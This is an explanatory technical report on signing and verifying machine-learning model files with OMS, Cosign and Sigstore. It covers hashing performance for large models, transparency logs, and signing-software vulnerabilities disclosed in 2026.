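Red Hat tried the third case on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. Verification succeeded on the original files. After the tester deleted config.json, verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". This was misleading, because the signature was still valid and the files had changed. The message also didn't name the missing file. Since version 1.1.0, the error has included details of the cause.

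Strict comparison can also reject copies that nobody has tampered with. Many people download only part of a model. A typical GPT-2 user, for example, needs only one of the repository's seven weight formats. If the publisher signed the whole directory, a partial copy fails verification because some of the signed files are missing. The release notes include an option for extra files but none for missing ones.

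Verification can also fail on a copy made with Git if a separate program, Git LFS, hasn't yet replaced the pointer files with the real weights. The library then hashes the pointer and gets a digest that doesn't match the signed one. IBM's instructions for checking Granite models, *Signature verification*, therefore have users fetch every large file first and make sure they haven't added, removed or modified anything. IBM still describes its model signing as experimental.

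### Ignored files and symbolic links

When signing a directory, the library by default skips the .git and .github folders and the .gitignore and .gitattributes files. A model has a .git folder when it is copied with Git but not when it is downloaded through a browser, so a signature that covered the folder would fail for some users. The library also skips the signature file itself, because the file can't contain its own digest.

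Publishers can exclude other paths. Sigstore's example leaves out README.md, which seems reasonable because publishers often correct documentation after a release and would otherwise have to sign the model again each time. If a publisher excludes a folder, the library skips everything inside it.

Anyone who can change an excluded file can do so without affecting the signature. This can be dangerous even for a README. In May 2026, people's computers were infected after they followed instructions in the fake Privacy Filter repository's description to run a script.

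Before version 1.1.0, recipients had to know which paths the publisher had excluded and exclude the same ones. Newer signatures record the excluded paths, and the library skips them automatically. Because the record is part of the signed statement, an attacker can't add to it. A recipient who wants to know what a signature covers should read the statement, since a check can succeed even if the directory contains files the signature doesn't cover.

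Recipients can exclude paths too, but if they exclude a file that the publisher signed, the signed list still contains it and the comparison should fail. Excluding a path is useful for files that appeared after signing, such as a user's notes or a log. It is safer than "ignore_unsigned_files", which accepts any number of unknown files under any name, including some that could affect how the model runs, as a later section explains. However, one of the sample commands in the Go version's instructions turns on "ignore_unsigned_files" without explaining why, and users tend to copy sample commands.

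A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file stored somewhere else. If the library finds one when signing or checking a model, it stops with an error, because following links would take it outside the model directory, which it otherwise never leaves. The "allow_symlinks" option allows links. Some users will need it because Hugging Face's download software usually keeps one shared store of files on the user's computer and fills each model's folder with links to it, so checking a model in that folder instead of in an ordinary copy causes the error. With the option on, the library hashes the files that the links point to, so a changed file still causes a failure.

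### What OMS leaves to others

OMS doesn't require any particular kind of key. Publishers can even sign with a certificate they issued to themselves, or keep the private key in a hardware device that never reveals it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every publisher sign with a Sigstore login. Sigstore is recommending its own service, but the advice fits what happened on PyPI, where problems with long-lived keys caused nearly all the invalid signatures.

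This flexibility probably helped OMS win support from companies that already had their own key systems. It also means that recipients can't know from the phrase "signed with OMS" what they must obtain before checking a signature. Even if two publishers both follow the format correctly, recipients may need a public key for one and an email address and login provider for the other.

The format also allows annotations, which are extra fields about the model. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed them as optional, with software support to follow. They said annotations could cover training data sources, hardware and compliance records. The OpenSSF group is working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body. The fields have no agreed meaning yet, so if one publisher writes "training data: public web" and another lists 40 datasets, a program can't compare the two.

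Signing also wouldn't make an annotation true. A signature on a statement about training data shows who made the statement, but the publisher could be mistaken or lying. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) accepts this limit and bases its approach on it. Recipients decide whose claims they trust, check that the signature is genuine, and lower their trust in an author whose claim turns out to be false. This approach is sensible for claims that somebody can eventually test. It offers less protection against claims that outsiders can't test, which for most models include claims about the contents of the training data.

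Some contributors don't want this information in the OMS signature at all. Ralph Bean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that a model collects signed records over its lifetime. The publisher may attach a record of how it built the model, and a security company may add scan results months later. Some projects append these records to a single file. If the OMS signature covered that file, adding one scan result would invalidate the signature on the whole model. Bean therefore wants each record to have its own signature, and he opposes extending OMS to hold information that would fit better in another kind of record.

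The drawback is that someone could delete an unfavorable scan result without invalidating the OMS signature. Bean says recipients who care about a certain record can refuse models that arrive without it. That works for records they know to expect, such as a build record from the publisher, but not for a warning they have never heard of. His basic point still seems right, because a publisher can't sign records that don't exist yet.

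In the current software, the default check fails if someone adds a scan result to the model directory after signing, because the signature doesn't list that file. In December 2025, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed that the library skip files with certain names and endings, including claims.jsonl and .sig. In April 2026 the group put the change on hold until Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, could propose a more general way to handle exclusions. Until then, recipients have to exclude such files themselves, or publishers have to keep them outside the model directory.

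### Signing a model in a container registry

Many companies already distribute their software as container images, and some now store models in the same registries. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) defines the formats for these registries. CNCF (2025), a foundation for cloud software, describes the ModelPack project as a vendor-neutral standard. ModelPack aims to let registry software handle models from different suppliers in the same way. Companies can sign models in these registries with Cosign, which predates OMS and is Sigstore's tool for signing container images.

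A registry stores a model as one or more packages, called layers, and a short manifest that lists the digest of each layer. The publisher signs a small record that contains the registry manifest's own digest, as Sigstore's documentation for Cosign shows. The signature therefore covers the manifest, and through it the layers and the files inside them. Debian protects its archive with the same kind of chain of digests.

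| | OMS | Cosign |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher signs | A list of files and their digests | The digest of the registry manifest |
| Where the signature is | In a file that can travel with the model | In the registry, next to the model |
| What the recipient needs to check it | All the signed files | Only the registry manifest |
| Checking files already on disk | Built in | Needs an extra step |
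| Same files, packaged differently | Signature stays valid | Publisher has to sign again |

Cosign's main advantage is speed. A company can check the signature before it downloads any weights, and the registry software compares each layer with its digest as the layer arrives. Companies that already check signatures on their container images can also apply the same rules to models.

Cosign signs a manifest in the registry, so once software has unpacked the model, the signature doesn't help anyone check whether a directory of weights on a server has changed. An OMS signature allows that check at any time. It also remains valid if someone copies the model from Hugging Face to a registry and back, provided the files are the same at the end. The old Cosign signature would not cover the same files packed into layers with a different compression setting, because that would produce a new registry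 manifest.

Publishers can use both OMS and Cosign by putting model.sig inside the package with the other files, then signing the package with Cosign. The company that runs the model checks the Cosign signature before downloading and the OMS signature after unpacking.

The two newer versions of the model-signing software are meant to let one signature verify a model both in a registry and on disk. The Go version can sign a registry manifest without having the model's files, and later compare files on disk with the layers listed in the manifest, matching them by their recorded file names. Securesign's version signs a model directly in the registry, attaches the signature and has an option for checking a downloaded copy against it. The official instructions for version 1.1.1 include neither feature, so recipients may need the same software that the publisher used. The Go version's comparison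 also depends on how the publisher packed the model. If each layer is a single uncompressed file, its digest is the same in the registry and on disk. If the publisher put several files into one compressed archive, the manifest contains only the archive's digest, which doesn't match any of the individual files.

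## How can very large models be hashed quickly enough?

Computing the signature takes a few milliseconds, whatever the model's size. Nearly all the work in signing or checking a large model is reading and hashing its files, which takes longer for larger models.

### Why hashing takes longer than signing

A publisher signs a digest of the manifest, so the signing step handles a few dozen bytes regardless of model size. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) signed a 558-byte statement containing a single model digest in 8.94 milliseconds.

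Hashing has to cover every byte. SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes. For each block *mᵢ* it computes

*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *mᵢ*),

where *f* is a fixed mixing function and the last *h* is the digest. A 140 GB model has about 2.2 billion such blocks. Because each step needs the result of the one before, several processor cores can't divide one file between them and still get its ordinary SHA-256 digest.

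In early timings published by Sigstore, an 8 KB model took one second to sign, most of it probably spent contacting Sigstore's servers. Falcon-7B, a 14 GB language model, took 2.1 seconds, so hashing it added about a second. Most disks cannot supply data that fast, which suggests that the files were already in memory. Sigstore's benchmark instructions describe a single run on a server with 48 virtual processors and 200 GB of memory.

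### The arithmetic for a 140 GB model

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, reports rates from tests of the model-signing library on an unspecified machine. These rates can be used to estimate how long a check would take.

In the largest test, Schrock hashed a 2.2 TB directory for Llama 3.1 405B. The directory presumably held more than one copy of the weights, since one copy needs only 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. Hashing took about 1,940 seconds, or 1.13 GB per second, and Schrock identified the disk as the bottleneck. Tests on Falcon-7B mainly measured hashing speed, because the model is small enough for the computer to keep in memory between runs. The fastest took 1.64 seconds, or 8.5 GB per second across several cores.

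One core probably hashes about 1.4 GB per second, a rate inferred from Schrock's test on Falcon-7B. When Schrock divided the model into slices of up to 5.4 GB, hashing took 4.0 seconds. A single core hashes each slice from start to finish, so this was probably the time for one full slice.

| Step | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from Schrock's disk | 1.13 GB/s | 123 s |
| Hashing on one core | 1.4 GB/s | 103 s |
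| Hashing on several cores | 8.5 GB/s | 16 s |
| Signing | Does not depend on size | About 0.01 s |

If the software hashes one piece while it reads the next, the total time is close to the longer of the two times, which here is the disk's two minutes. Even a single core could hash data as fast as the disk reads it, so a faster hash function would save almost no time.

With faster storage, hashing becomes the bottleneck. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a rate of 32 GB per second for PCIe 5.0, the connection through which data reaches a graphics processor (GPU). Storage fast enough to use its full bandwidth would deliver 140 GB in 4.4 seconds, but hashing that data at Schrock's best rate would take 16 seconds.

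Two minutes of hashing hardly matters to someone who downloads a model once, but it matters more to a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises. The service may also read the files twice, once to check them and once to load them, unless the computer has enough memory to keep them after the first read.

### Files, slices and cores

The simplest way to speed up hashing is to hash each file on a different core. This works well for large models because publishers usually split the weights into several files anyway. Hugging Face's default is 5 GB per file, according to *change default shard size to 1GB* (Schrock, 2025), so a 140 GB model would have about 28 weight files. Hashing the model then takes at least as long as one core needs to hash the largest file.

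Slicing the files removes that limit, but the slice size matters. Schrock's tests included these:

| Approximate slice size | Falcon-7B: time | Falcon-7B: manifest | Llama 405B: time | Llama 405B: manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 10.0 s | 7.8 MB | 2,043 s | 703 MB |
| 50 MB | 2.0 s | 160 KB | 1,941 s | 14.2 MB |
| 1 GB | 1.9 s | 11.6 KB | 1,940 s | 789 KB |
| 2 GB | 1.6 s | 7.6 KB | 1,940 s | 469 KB |
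| 10 GB | 7.3 s | 4.2 KB | No result | No result |

With very small slices, the library spends much of its time on bookkeeping, while very large ones leave most cores idle. For Llama, the slice size barely affected the hashing time because the cores were waiting for the disk, but it greatly affected the size of the manifest. The library's default slice size was then 1 MB, which would have given Llama a signature file of at least 703 MB.

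In February 2025, the project raised the default to 1 GB. Schrock reported that hashing became 5 to 87 percent faster and manifests shrank by 99.9 percent. The 5 percent gain matches the result of the Llama test.

Slicing causes recipients little trouble because their software reads the slice size from the signed statement. A small drawback is that the manifest no longer contains a digest for each whole file, so nobody can compare it directly with the SHA-256 values in a hub's Git pointer files.

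### Tree hashes and faster hash functions

A tree hash, or Merkle tree, lets many cores work on one file and still produces a single digest. The software cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. For four blocks, the final digest (the "root") is

*R* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*b*₁) ‖ *H*(*b*₂)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*b*₃) ‖ *H*(*b*₄)) ).

A change to any block changes the root. An OMS manifest with slices is already close to a two-level tree, since the publisher hashes each slice separately and then signs a digest that covers the whole list.

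Trees also make it faster to rehash a model after a small change. A 140 GB model split into 8,192-byte blocks has about 17 million blocks, but a publisher who changes one block needs to recompute only the roughly 25 digests on the path from that block to the root. A recipient with a fresh download still has to hash every block, because they can't otherwise know which ones have changed.

Another option is a faster hash function. BLAKE3, which the model-signing library has supported since version 1.1.0, uses a tree internally, so several cores can hash one file. The gain from other functions depends on the processor. Gan and Ghodsi note that modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which makes it hard to find a faster function on those machines.

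| Method | What the manifest contains | Can the standard library check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files in parallel | One ordinary digest per file | Yes |
| Slices in parallel | One digest per slice | Yes |
| BLAKE3 | The same layout, with BLAKE3 digests | Yes, from version 1.1.0 |
| A separate tree hash of the weights | One root, or one root per layer | No |

The last method fails because the verifier must use the signer's block size and rules for joining digests. The library could add such a method, but Sigstore's documentation describes support only for whole files and slices.

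### Sentry: hashing weights in GPU memory

Most large models run on GPUs, so their weights must be loaded into GPU memory. GPUs have thousands of small cores, which makes them well suited to tree hashes. NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology also lets them read data from storage without passing it through the main processor (CPU). Checking the model on the CPU would mean giving up this direct transfer. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned GPU hashing as a possible future feature of the model-signing library.

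Gan and Ghodsi, of Purdue University, presented a working version, called Sentry, at a security conference in October 2025. Sentry loads the weights into GPU memory, hashes them there and checks the result against a signature. They argue that a model should be checked before every use, because an insider could alter it after the first check. Their example is an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

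PyTorch, which Gan and Ghodsi used to load models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. They tried three ways to hash the layers. Copying them all into one continuous block doubled the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately used little memory and could show which layer had changed, but was usually the slowest. Hashing the layers in place, using a lookup table to find them, was fastest in most tests. For GPT2-XL, the largest model they tried, this needed only 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8.6 GB for copying.

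One experiment compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, with a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU on models of 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The baseline followed Sigstore's usual procedure, which hashes the model sequentially, and took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL. Hashing in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times faster.

The largest figure is for the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which model signatures normally use, the three methods gave speedups of 1.1 to 30 times. Even these figures probably overstate the advantage over current signing software, which can hash slices on many CPU cores at once. In Schrock's tests on Falcon-7B, reducing the slice size from 10 GB to 2 GB made hashing more than four times faster without a GPU.

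The speedups are also for hashing alone. If a disk takes two minutes to deliver the weights, Sentry can't shorten that time, though it does avoid reading them a second time. Gan and Ghodsi ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still goes through CPU memory, so they didn't measure its full benefit. None of their models came close to 140 GB, a size that would have required several of their GPUs.

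Sentry also checks training data, for which it uses lattice hashing. The software hashes each item and adds up the results:

*L* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*xₙ*) mod *q*.

Since the order of addition doesn't matter, Sentry can check a dataset while the training software shuffles it, keeping a separate total for each provider. In tests, loading, checking and preparing the data ran up to 27 times faster than on the CPU for CIFAR-10 (small images) and up to 10 times faster for HellaSwag (short texts). But the total is complete only after the last item, so a model could train on altered data for a full pass before the check failed.

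The way Sentry adds digests may also be a weakness, because an attacker could look for a set of altered items whose digests add up to the correct total. Shorter totals make this easier, and Sentry uses 64 bytes, while Facebook's original design uses 2,048. Gan and Ghodsi do not separately analyze the security of the shorter version, so relying on their tree hashes is safer.

Sentry puts its digests in the usual Sigstore bundle, but recipients need software that can compute its tree. Recipients without a GPU can compute the same digest on a CPU, though more slowly. Four different NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results. The digest covers only the weights as they are in memory, so a publisher would still need an ordinary signature for the chat template, tokenizer and other files.

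Sentry is designed to catch changes made before the weights reach the GPU, whether on the hub, in transit or on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the checking is secure. This has to include the GPU and its driver, the software that controls it, since a malicious driver could falsely report that the check had passed. Publishers who sign with Sentry also copy their private key into GPU memory, so they can't keep it locked in a hardware device. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that secure enclaves, isolated areas inside newer GPUs, could reduce the trust required. They report no deployment outside their tests.

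### Intel's proposal for large models

In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs also published a design for hashing models on GPUs. It is meant for models larger than 100 GB and uses a programming system that works with several makers' GPUs, although they optimized it for Intel's.

Their main security concern is the time between checking a model and using it. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could change them after the check. Hashing the weights in GPU memory, just before the model runs, would give the attacker less time to do this.

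Spoczynski and Melara say their method reduces the check for a 100 GB model "from minutes to seconds", but their "Performance Results" section is empty, and they report no test machine, CPU baseline or measured times. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can't include moving the data to the GPU, because that alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at their own figure for PCIe 5.0. Even so, the approach may well be fast, as Sentry's results suggest.

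Many large models don't fit on one GPU. The paper proposes either spreading the model over several GPUs, each of which hashes its own part, or loading one piece at a time, hashing it and clearing the memory for the next. The second method would reopen the gap between hashing the weights and using them, which the design is meant to close, because the software has to load the weights again before running the model.

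The sample code for PyTorch has the same problem. It hashes the model file, then reads it again to load the weights, so an attacker could replace the file between the two reads. The code also marks the model as verified once it computes a digest. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys, and without them it would accept any file.

The design requires trusting less of the computer than Sentry does. It uses Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, so the host's operating system doesn't have to be trustworthy. But the GPU and its "execution environment", which presumably includes the driver, still have to be. Extending the isolation to the GPU requires TDX Connect, which Spoczynski and Melara treat as a future capability. Until then, the design offers GPU hashing without hardware proof that the check ran correctly. They call their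 implementation "production-ready" but report no deployment.

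## How does Sigstore let a publisher sign without a long-lived key?

Sigstore ties each signature to a login instead of a long-lived key. The publisher's software generates a key pair, signs once with the private key, and then deletes that key. The signature comes with a certificate naming the account used to log in. This is called "keyless" signing, although it still uses a key pair. It avoids most of the work of signing with an ordinary key, which publishers have to guard for years. They also have to get the matching public key to every recipient and, if the private key is stolen, persuade everyone to accept a replacement.

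### Signing with a login

Suppose Ana, who releases models for a small company, signs my-model with the account ana@example.com. The model-signing library hashes the files and writes the manifest, as it would for any OMS signature. The remaining steps take a few seconds:

1. The library opens a login page in Ana's browser, and she logs in with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Through a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), the provider returns a token, a short signed statement that this person controls ana@example.com. Sigstore never sees her password.
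2. The library generates a new key pair on her computer.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to ana@example.com for ten minutes.
4. The library signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and receives evidence that Rekor has recorded them. It may also get a signed timestamp from a separate service.
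6. It saves the signature, the certificate and the evidence in model.sig, then discards the private key.

The certificate's ten-minute lifetime is enough even for a model that takes half an hour to hash, because the library doesn't need the certificate until the manifest is ready.

Fulcio treats a valid token as enough proof that someone owns an email address, according to Sigstore's *Security Model*. It doesn't check whether Ana works for the company or has permission to release its models. If a thief gets into her account, Fulcio will give the thief the same certificate.

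Automated workflows can sign too. The service that runs the workflow supplies the token, so nobody has to log in, and the certificate names the workflow instead of a person. Sigstore recommends this for training pipelines, where the workflow that produces a model would also sign it. The publisher then doesn't have to tell recipients about a new signer whenever an employee leaves. But anyone who can start or alter the workflow can sign as the publisher, which is how the TanStack attackers got valid signatures. PyPI's *Security model* warns that publishers who sign this way still need to limit who can trigger a release.

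### Checking the signature years later

If somebody downloads my-model in 2029, Ana's certificate will have expired long ago. A website with an expired certificate would cause a browser warning, but Sigstore's software checks whether the certificate was valid when Ana signed. For a certificate valid from time *a* to time *b*, and a signature that the evidence dates to time *t*, it requires

*a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*.

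If Ana's certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 and the evidence shows she signed at 14:02, the check succeeds no matter how much later the recipient runs it.

Before comparing the files with the manifest, the recipient's software also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the account and login provider the recipient expects, that the signature matches the certificate's public key, and that Rekor recorded the signature. The bundle contains all the evidence, so the software can do this offline if it already has Sigstore's root keys.

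The date matters because someone might have copied Ana's private key before her computer discarded it. If the software ignored expiry dates, the thief could use the key to sign malicious models for years. With the time check, the thief can use it only until 14:10. A certificate that lasted for years would remove the need for a timestamp, but Ana would have to protect the key for all that time.

Rekor originally supplied the time from its own clock. The Sigstore project acknowledges that outsiders couldn't verify this clock and that Rekor didn't store the time in the tamper-evident part of the log. Someone who controlled Rekor could therefore have changed a recorded time without anyone noticing.

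Sigstore later added support for timestamp authorities, independent services that sign a statement that a certain digest existed at a certain time. Changing the time would invalidate the authority's signature. Anyone can run such a service, so a company or software registry can use its own instead of Sigstore's.

The timestamp covers Ana's signature rather than her model. A timestamp on the model alone would prove only that the files existed at 14:02, so a thief with her key could sign those files a year later and attach the old timestamp. Timestamping the signature is meant to prevent this, since nobody should be able to produce the signature in advance.

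Time checks are easy to get slightly wrong. Fulcio's certificate for Ana depends on Fulcio's own certificates, which also expire. OSV's *GHSA-wfqv-66vq-46rm* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images. Cosign checked that the authority's certificates were valid when the signer's certificate began, but not when the signature was made. In the entry's example, the signer's certificate starts at 1:00 p.m., the authority's certificates then expire, and Cosign accepts a signature made at 2:30 p.m. The flaw was minor and did not affect users of the public Sigstore service, but it could affect companies that run their own.

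### How the transparency log works

Rekor is a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but which nobody should be able to remove entries from. Fulcio must publish every certificate it issues in a similar log, and the recipient's software must reject any certificate that is missing from it. Fulcio's log shows who obtained a certificate, and Rekor shows what they signed with it.

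Both logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that also speeds up hashing of large models, and the operator signs the tree's root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the few digests needed to recompute the root from it. In a log with four entries, the proof for the third entry *b*₃ consists of two digests: *h*₄, which is the digest of the fourth entry, and *h*₁₂, which covers the first two. The recipient's software computes

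*R* = *H*( *h*₁₂ ‖ *H*( *H*(*b*₃) ‖ *h*₄ ) )

and compares *R* with the signed root. This is called an inclusion proof. It grows very slowly with the log, so for a billion entries it needs only about 30 digests, or roughly 1 KB.

A similar proof shows that a newer root covers all the old entries in their original order, followed by the new ones. If the operator deletes or edits an old entry, no such proof exists, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change.

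A dishonest operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log, one with a forged signature to show to recipients and one without it to show to the publisher. Each version would look consistent to the people who saw it. The usual defense is to have independent "witnesses" sign each root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw, so they would refuse to sign two conflicting versions. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced that the new version of the log would have built-in witnessing.

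Rekor v2 is also cheaper to run. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Rekor v2 publishes its log as fixed files instead of answering each query from a live database. One of NVIDIA's software projects already uses Rekor v2 by default, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists support for it in Cosign and in the Go, Python and Java libraries. Sigstore removed timestamps from the new log, so signers who use it also need a timestamp authority.

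### What monitoring can and can't do

A publisher can run a program that checks new log entries for the publisher's accounts and workflows. Each matching entry shows the time of signing, the identity used, and the digest of what was signed. If Ana's company released nothing on Sunday but the log shows that ana@example.com signed something at 3 a.m. that day, somebody has probably taken over her account.

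The log also helps the publisher work out the damage after a break-in. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* shows how to list everything a compromised account signed. It says the log forces an attacker to "move in the open", because recipients will reject a signature that isn't in the log. If an ordinary key were stolen, the publisher would have no such list, and the attacker could send a malicious model to a single victim without anyone else seeing the signature.

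But the log doesn't stop anyone from signing. Rekor records a thief's signature exactly as it records Ana's, and a recipient who downloads the model a minute later will see a successful check. An insider with access to the right account can also release a new model signed as the company, and the log only gives the company a way to find out. Sigstore has therefore overstated the case in saying that logging means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

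A publisher finds out that someone has signed a malicious release under its identity only if it is checking the log. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor their identities, check the logs for consistency and turn on two-factor authentication for every account they sign with. A small publisher may do none of this. Even a careful one could miss a malicious release that came from its usual workflow, because the log entry would look like all the others. To notice it, the publisher would have to compare the log with a separate record of planned releases.

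The protection logging offers also depends on whether the recipient's software requires certificates to be in a log. In October 2026, researchers revealed that eight certificate authorities belonging to the Indian company eMudhra had weak private keys, which attackers could have recovered and used to impersonate websites. Public certificate logs contained no evidence that anyone had done so. However, Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* quotes the researchers' warning that many programs other than browsers don't have this requirement. Attackers could have targeted those programs without leaving a trace.

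Cosign had a similar weakness until early 2026. An attacker could get it to accept a bundle whose log entry was unrelated to the file and signature being checked. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, someone who had stolen a publisher's identity or key could use this flaw to sign a file without the publisher ever finding that signature in the log. Cosign 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the problem.

Nobody can remove false entries from the log. The program for KubeCon (2025), a conference on cloud software, included a talk on this problem. Most people whose account is compromised want to recover it and keep using their name, but the attacker's signatures stay in the log under that name. Recipients therefore need a way to tell the owner's signatures from the attacker's.

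### What a public log reveals

The log's permanence is useful for security but bad for privacy. If Ana signs with her work address, that address goes into a public record that neither she nor her employer can delete. Anyone can look up everything she has signed and when. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announced a public copy of the whole log in BigQuery, Google's database service, which makes bulk searches easier. Researchers can use the copy to study how people sign software, but attackers can also use it to find out which employees sign a company's releases. Such a list would help someone who wanted to deceive a maintainer, as the axios attacker did.

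The log reveals less about the model itself. For an OMS signature, Rekor stores only a digest of the signed statement, so nobody can read the file names or recover the weights from the log. But a certificate for an automated workflow on GitHub names the repository and the workflow. If a company tests its signing process in a repository called example-lab/mini-2-release, the name reveals that Mini 2 exists. Even if the repository has a neutral name, a burst of signatures could suggest that a release is near. Anyone who later obtains the signed statement can also match it to the log and learn when the company had the model ready.

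Publishers can reduce these leaks without leaving the public service. They can sign through a workflow or a shared release account, which keeps employees' names out of the log. They can also use a plain key or a company certificate internally and wait until release day to make the public signature.

A company can also run its own copies of Fulcio, Rekor and a timestamp authority. Its employees still sign with their logins, but only the company can see the records. GitHub has such a service for private repositories, which uses timestamps instead of a public log. A timestamp authority poses much less privacy risk than a log because it receives only a digest, which doesn't reveal who signed or what they signed.

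A private instance works well when one team in a company hands a model to another. It is less useful for a public release, because outside recipients have to get the company's root certificate from somewhere they trust and can't inspect the log for certificates that the company or an intruder shouldn't have issued. A sensible compromise is to use the private instance during development and sign the final model again with the public one.

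Running an instance also takes a lot of work. Sigstore has operated its public service since early 2021, and in the experimental period its maintainers sometimes had to reset the data. Sigstore says the public Rekor now has staff on call at all hours and a target of 99.5 percent availability. That still allows about 3.6 hours of downtime a month. Publishers may be unable to sign during that time, but recipients can still check existing signatures.

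### The flaw disclosed in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Sigstore published a security advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, about a flaw that let an attacker keep using an expired certificate forever. Chainguard had found it with an AI-based security scanner and reported it on November 22. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that the attacker needed to steal only one login token.

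The flaw involved Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. To check an Ed25519 signature, software combines the public key with a number that it computes from the message. For one degenerate public key, the result is the same whatever the number is, much as multiplying by zero always gives zero, so one fixed signature is valid for every message. No honest signer would generate this key, but the signer's software chooses the key that it sends to Fulcio. An attacker could therefore send the degenerate key, and Sigstore accepted it.

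The time check should have limited the damage to ten minutes, but it failed because the timestamp covers the signature and not the model. Normally a new model needs a new signature, which needs a new timestamp, and by then the certificate has expired. With the degenerate key, the attacker could reuse the old signature for a new model, and the old timestamp still matched that signature. The recipient's software would have found a real certificate from Fulcio and a real timestamp from within the ten minutes.

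Changing Ana's password would not have helped, since the attacker would already have the certificate. Sigstore also had no routine way to revoke it, because its designers relied on short certificate lifetimes to make revocation unnecessary. That is normally reasonable, but here recipients were safe only after they updated their software.

Other parts of the design probably still offered some protection. Fulcio would have logged the original certificate, so a publisher monitoring that log could have seen that someone had obtained a certificate in its name. If the recipient's software required an entry in Rekor, each forged model should also have needed a new entry there. The newer timestamps made this attack possible, although they fixed a weakness in Rekor's old clock. Software that took the time from the old clock would presumably have rejected the forgeries, since their Rekor entries would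 have been dated after the certificate expired.

The key handling seems to have been a flaw on its own, although Chainguard says that neither it nor the timestamp design was. RustSec, which publishes security warnings about software written in Rust, treated the same mistake in another signing library as a vulnerability even though no timestamps were involved. That library's developers fixed it by rejecting degenerate keys. A second safeguard would be to have the timestamp cover both the signature and the signed statement, so that nobody could move the timestamp to a different model.

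Supporting more algorithms gives developers more special cases of this kind to handle. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (January 2026) described work to let Sigstore use several signature algorithms, including Ed25519. There is no evidence that this work caused the flaw. The work also let operators restrict which algorithms they accept, and a private instance that allowed only ECDSA, another common algorithm, would have refused the degenerate key.

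The flaw affected the model-signing library through sigstore-python, the Python software it uses for keyless signatures, so its users needed the corrected version of sigstore-python. It is unclear whether model-signing also needed a new release. A new installation normally gets the latest compatible version of sigstore-python, but an existing one keeps the old version until somebody updates it. The flaw shouldn't have affected recipients who check a model against a public key they already have from its publisher, because an attacker can't replace that key.

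### Whom recipients have to trust

Keyless signing spares the publisher from guarding a key, but it adds several organizations and programs that recipients have to rely on. Sigstore's own threat model considers the compromise of nearly all of them. They differ a great deal in how much harm an attacker could do by taking over just one:

| Party | What an attacker in control could do | What limits the damage |
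|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account or workflow | Sign malicious models as the publisher | The logs show the signatures to a publisher who monitors them |
| Login provider | Sign as any of its users | The same |
| Fulcio | Issue a certificate in anyone's name | Recipients' software rejects certificates that are not in the log |
| Operator of either log | Hide entries from the publisher | The operator can't forge a signature alone, and witnesses can catch conflicting versions |
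| Timestamp authority | Give a new signature an old date | The attacker also needs the private key for an expired certificate |
| Recipient's software | Accept any model | Little, unless the recipient also checks with another program |

Either the login provider or Fulcio alone can enable false signatures, but most publishers' weakest point is probably their own account or workflow. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, cites a headline that lists the model developer Mistral AI among the victims of the campaign that also hit TanStack. The attackers compromised ordinary software packages, but a developer could use the same kind of workflow to release a model.

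To check a token from a login provider, Fulcio downloads the provider's public keys from the web. Versions up to 1.8.5 followed redirects to other sites during this download, which could let a malicious or compromised provider plant false keys in Fulcio's memory, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-49478*. Version 1.8.6 blocks such redirects.

Recipients who don't want to depend on one log operator can require evidence from several logs, but this works only if the software counts the logs correctly. Before version 1.2.0, sigstore-go, the Go library for verifying Sigstore signatures, counted pieces of evidence without checking that they came from different logs. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-49834*, a single compromised log could therefore satisfy a rule that required two or more.

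Most of the flaws found in 2026 were in the software that recipients run, not in the underlying cryptography. A mistake in this software can cancel out every other safeguard, and even a quick fix protects only the people who install it. Before version 1.2.1, sigstore-go could accept new signatures made with a publisher's own long-lived key after that key had expired. Debian's *CVE-2026-54787* lists the fix in the distribution's newer branches but marks the much older copy in Debian 13 as still vulnerable.

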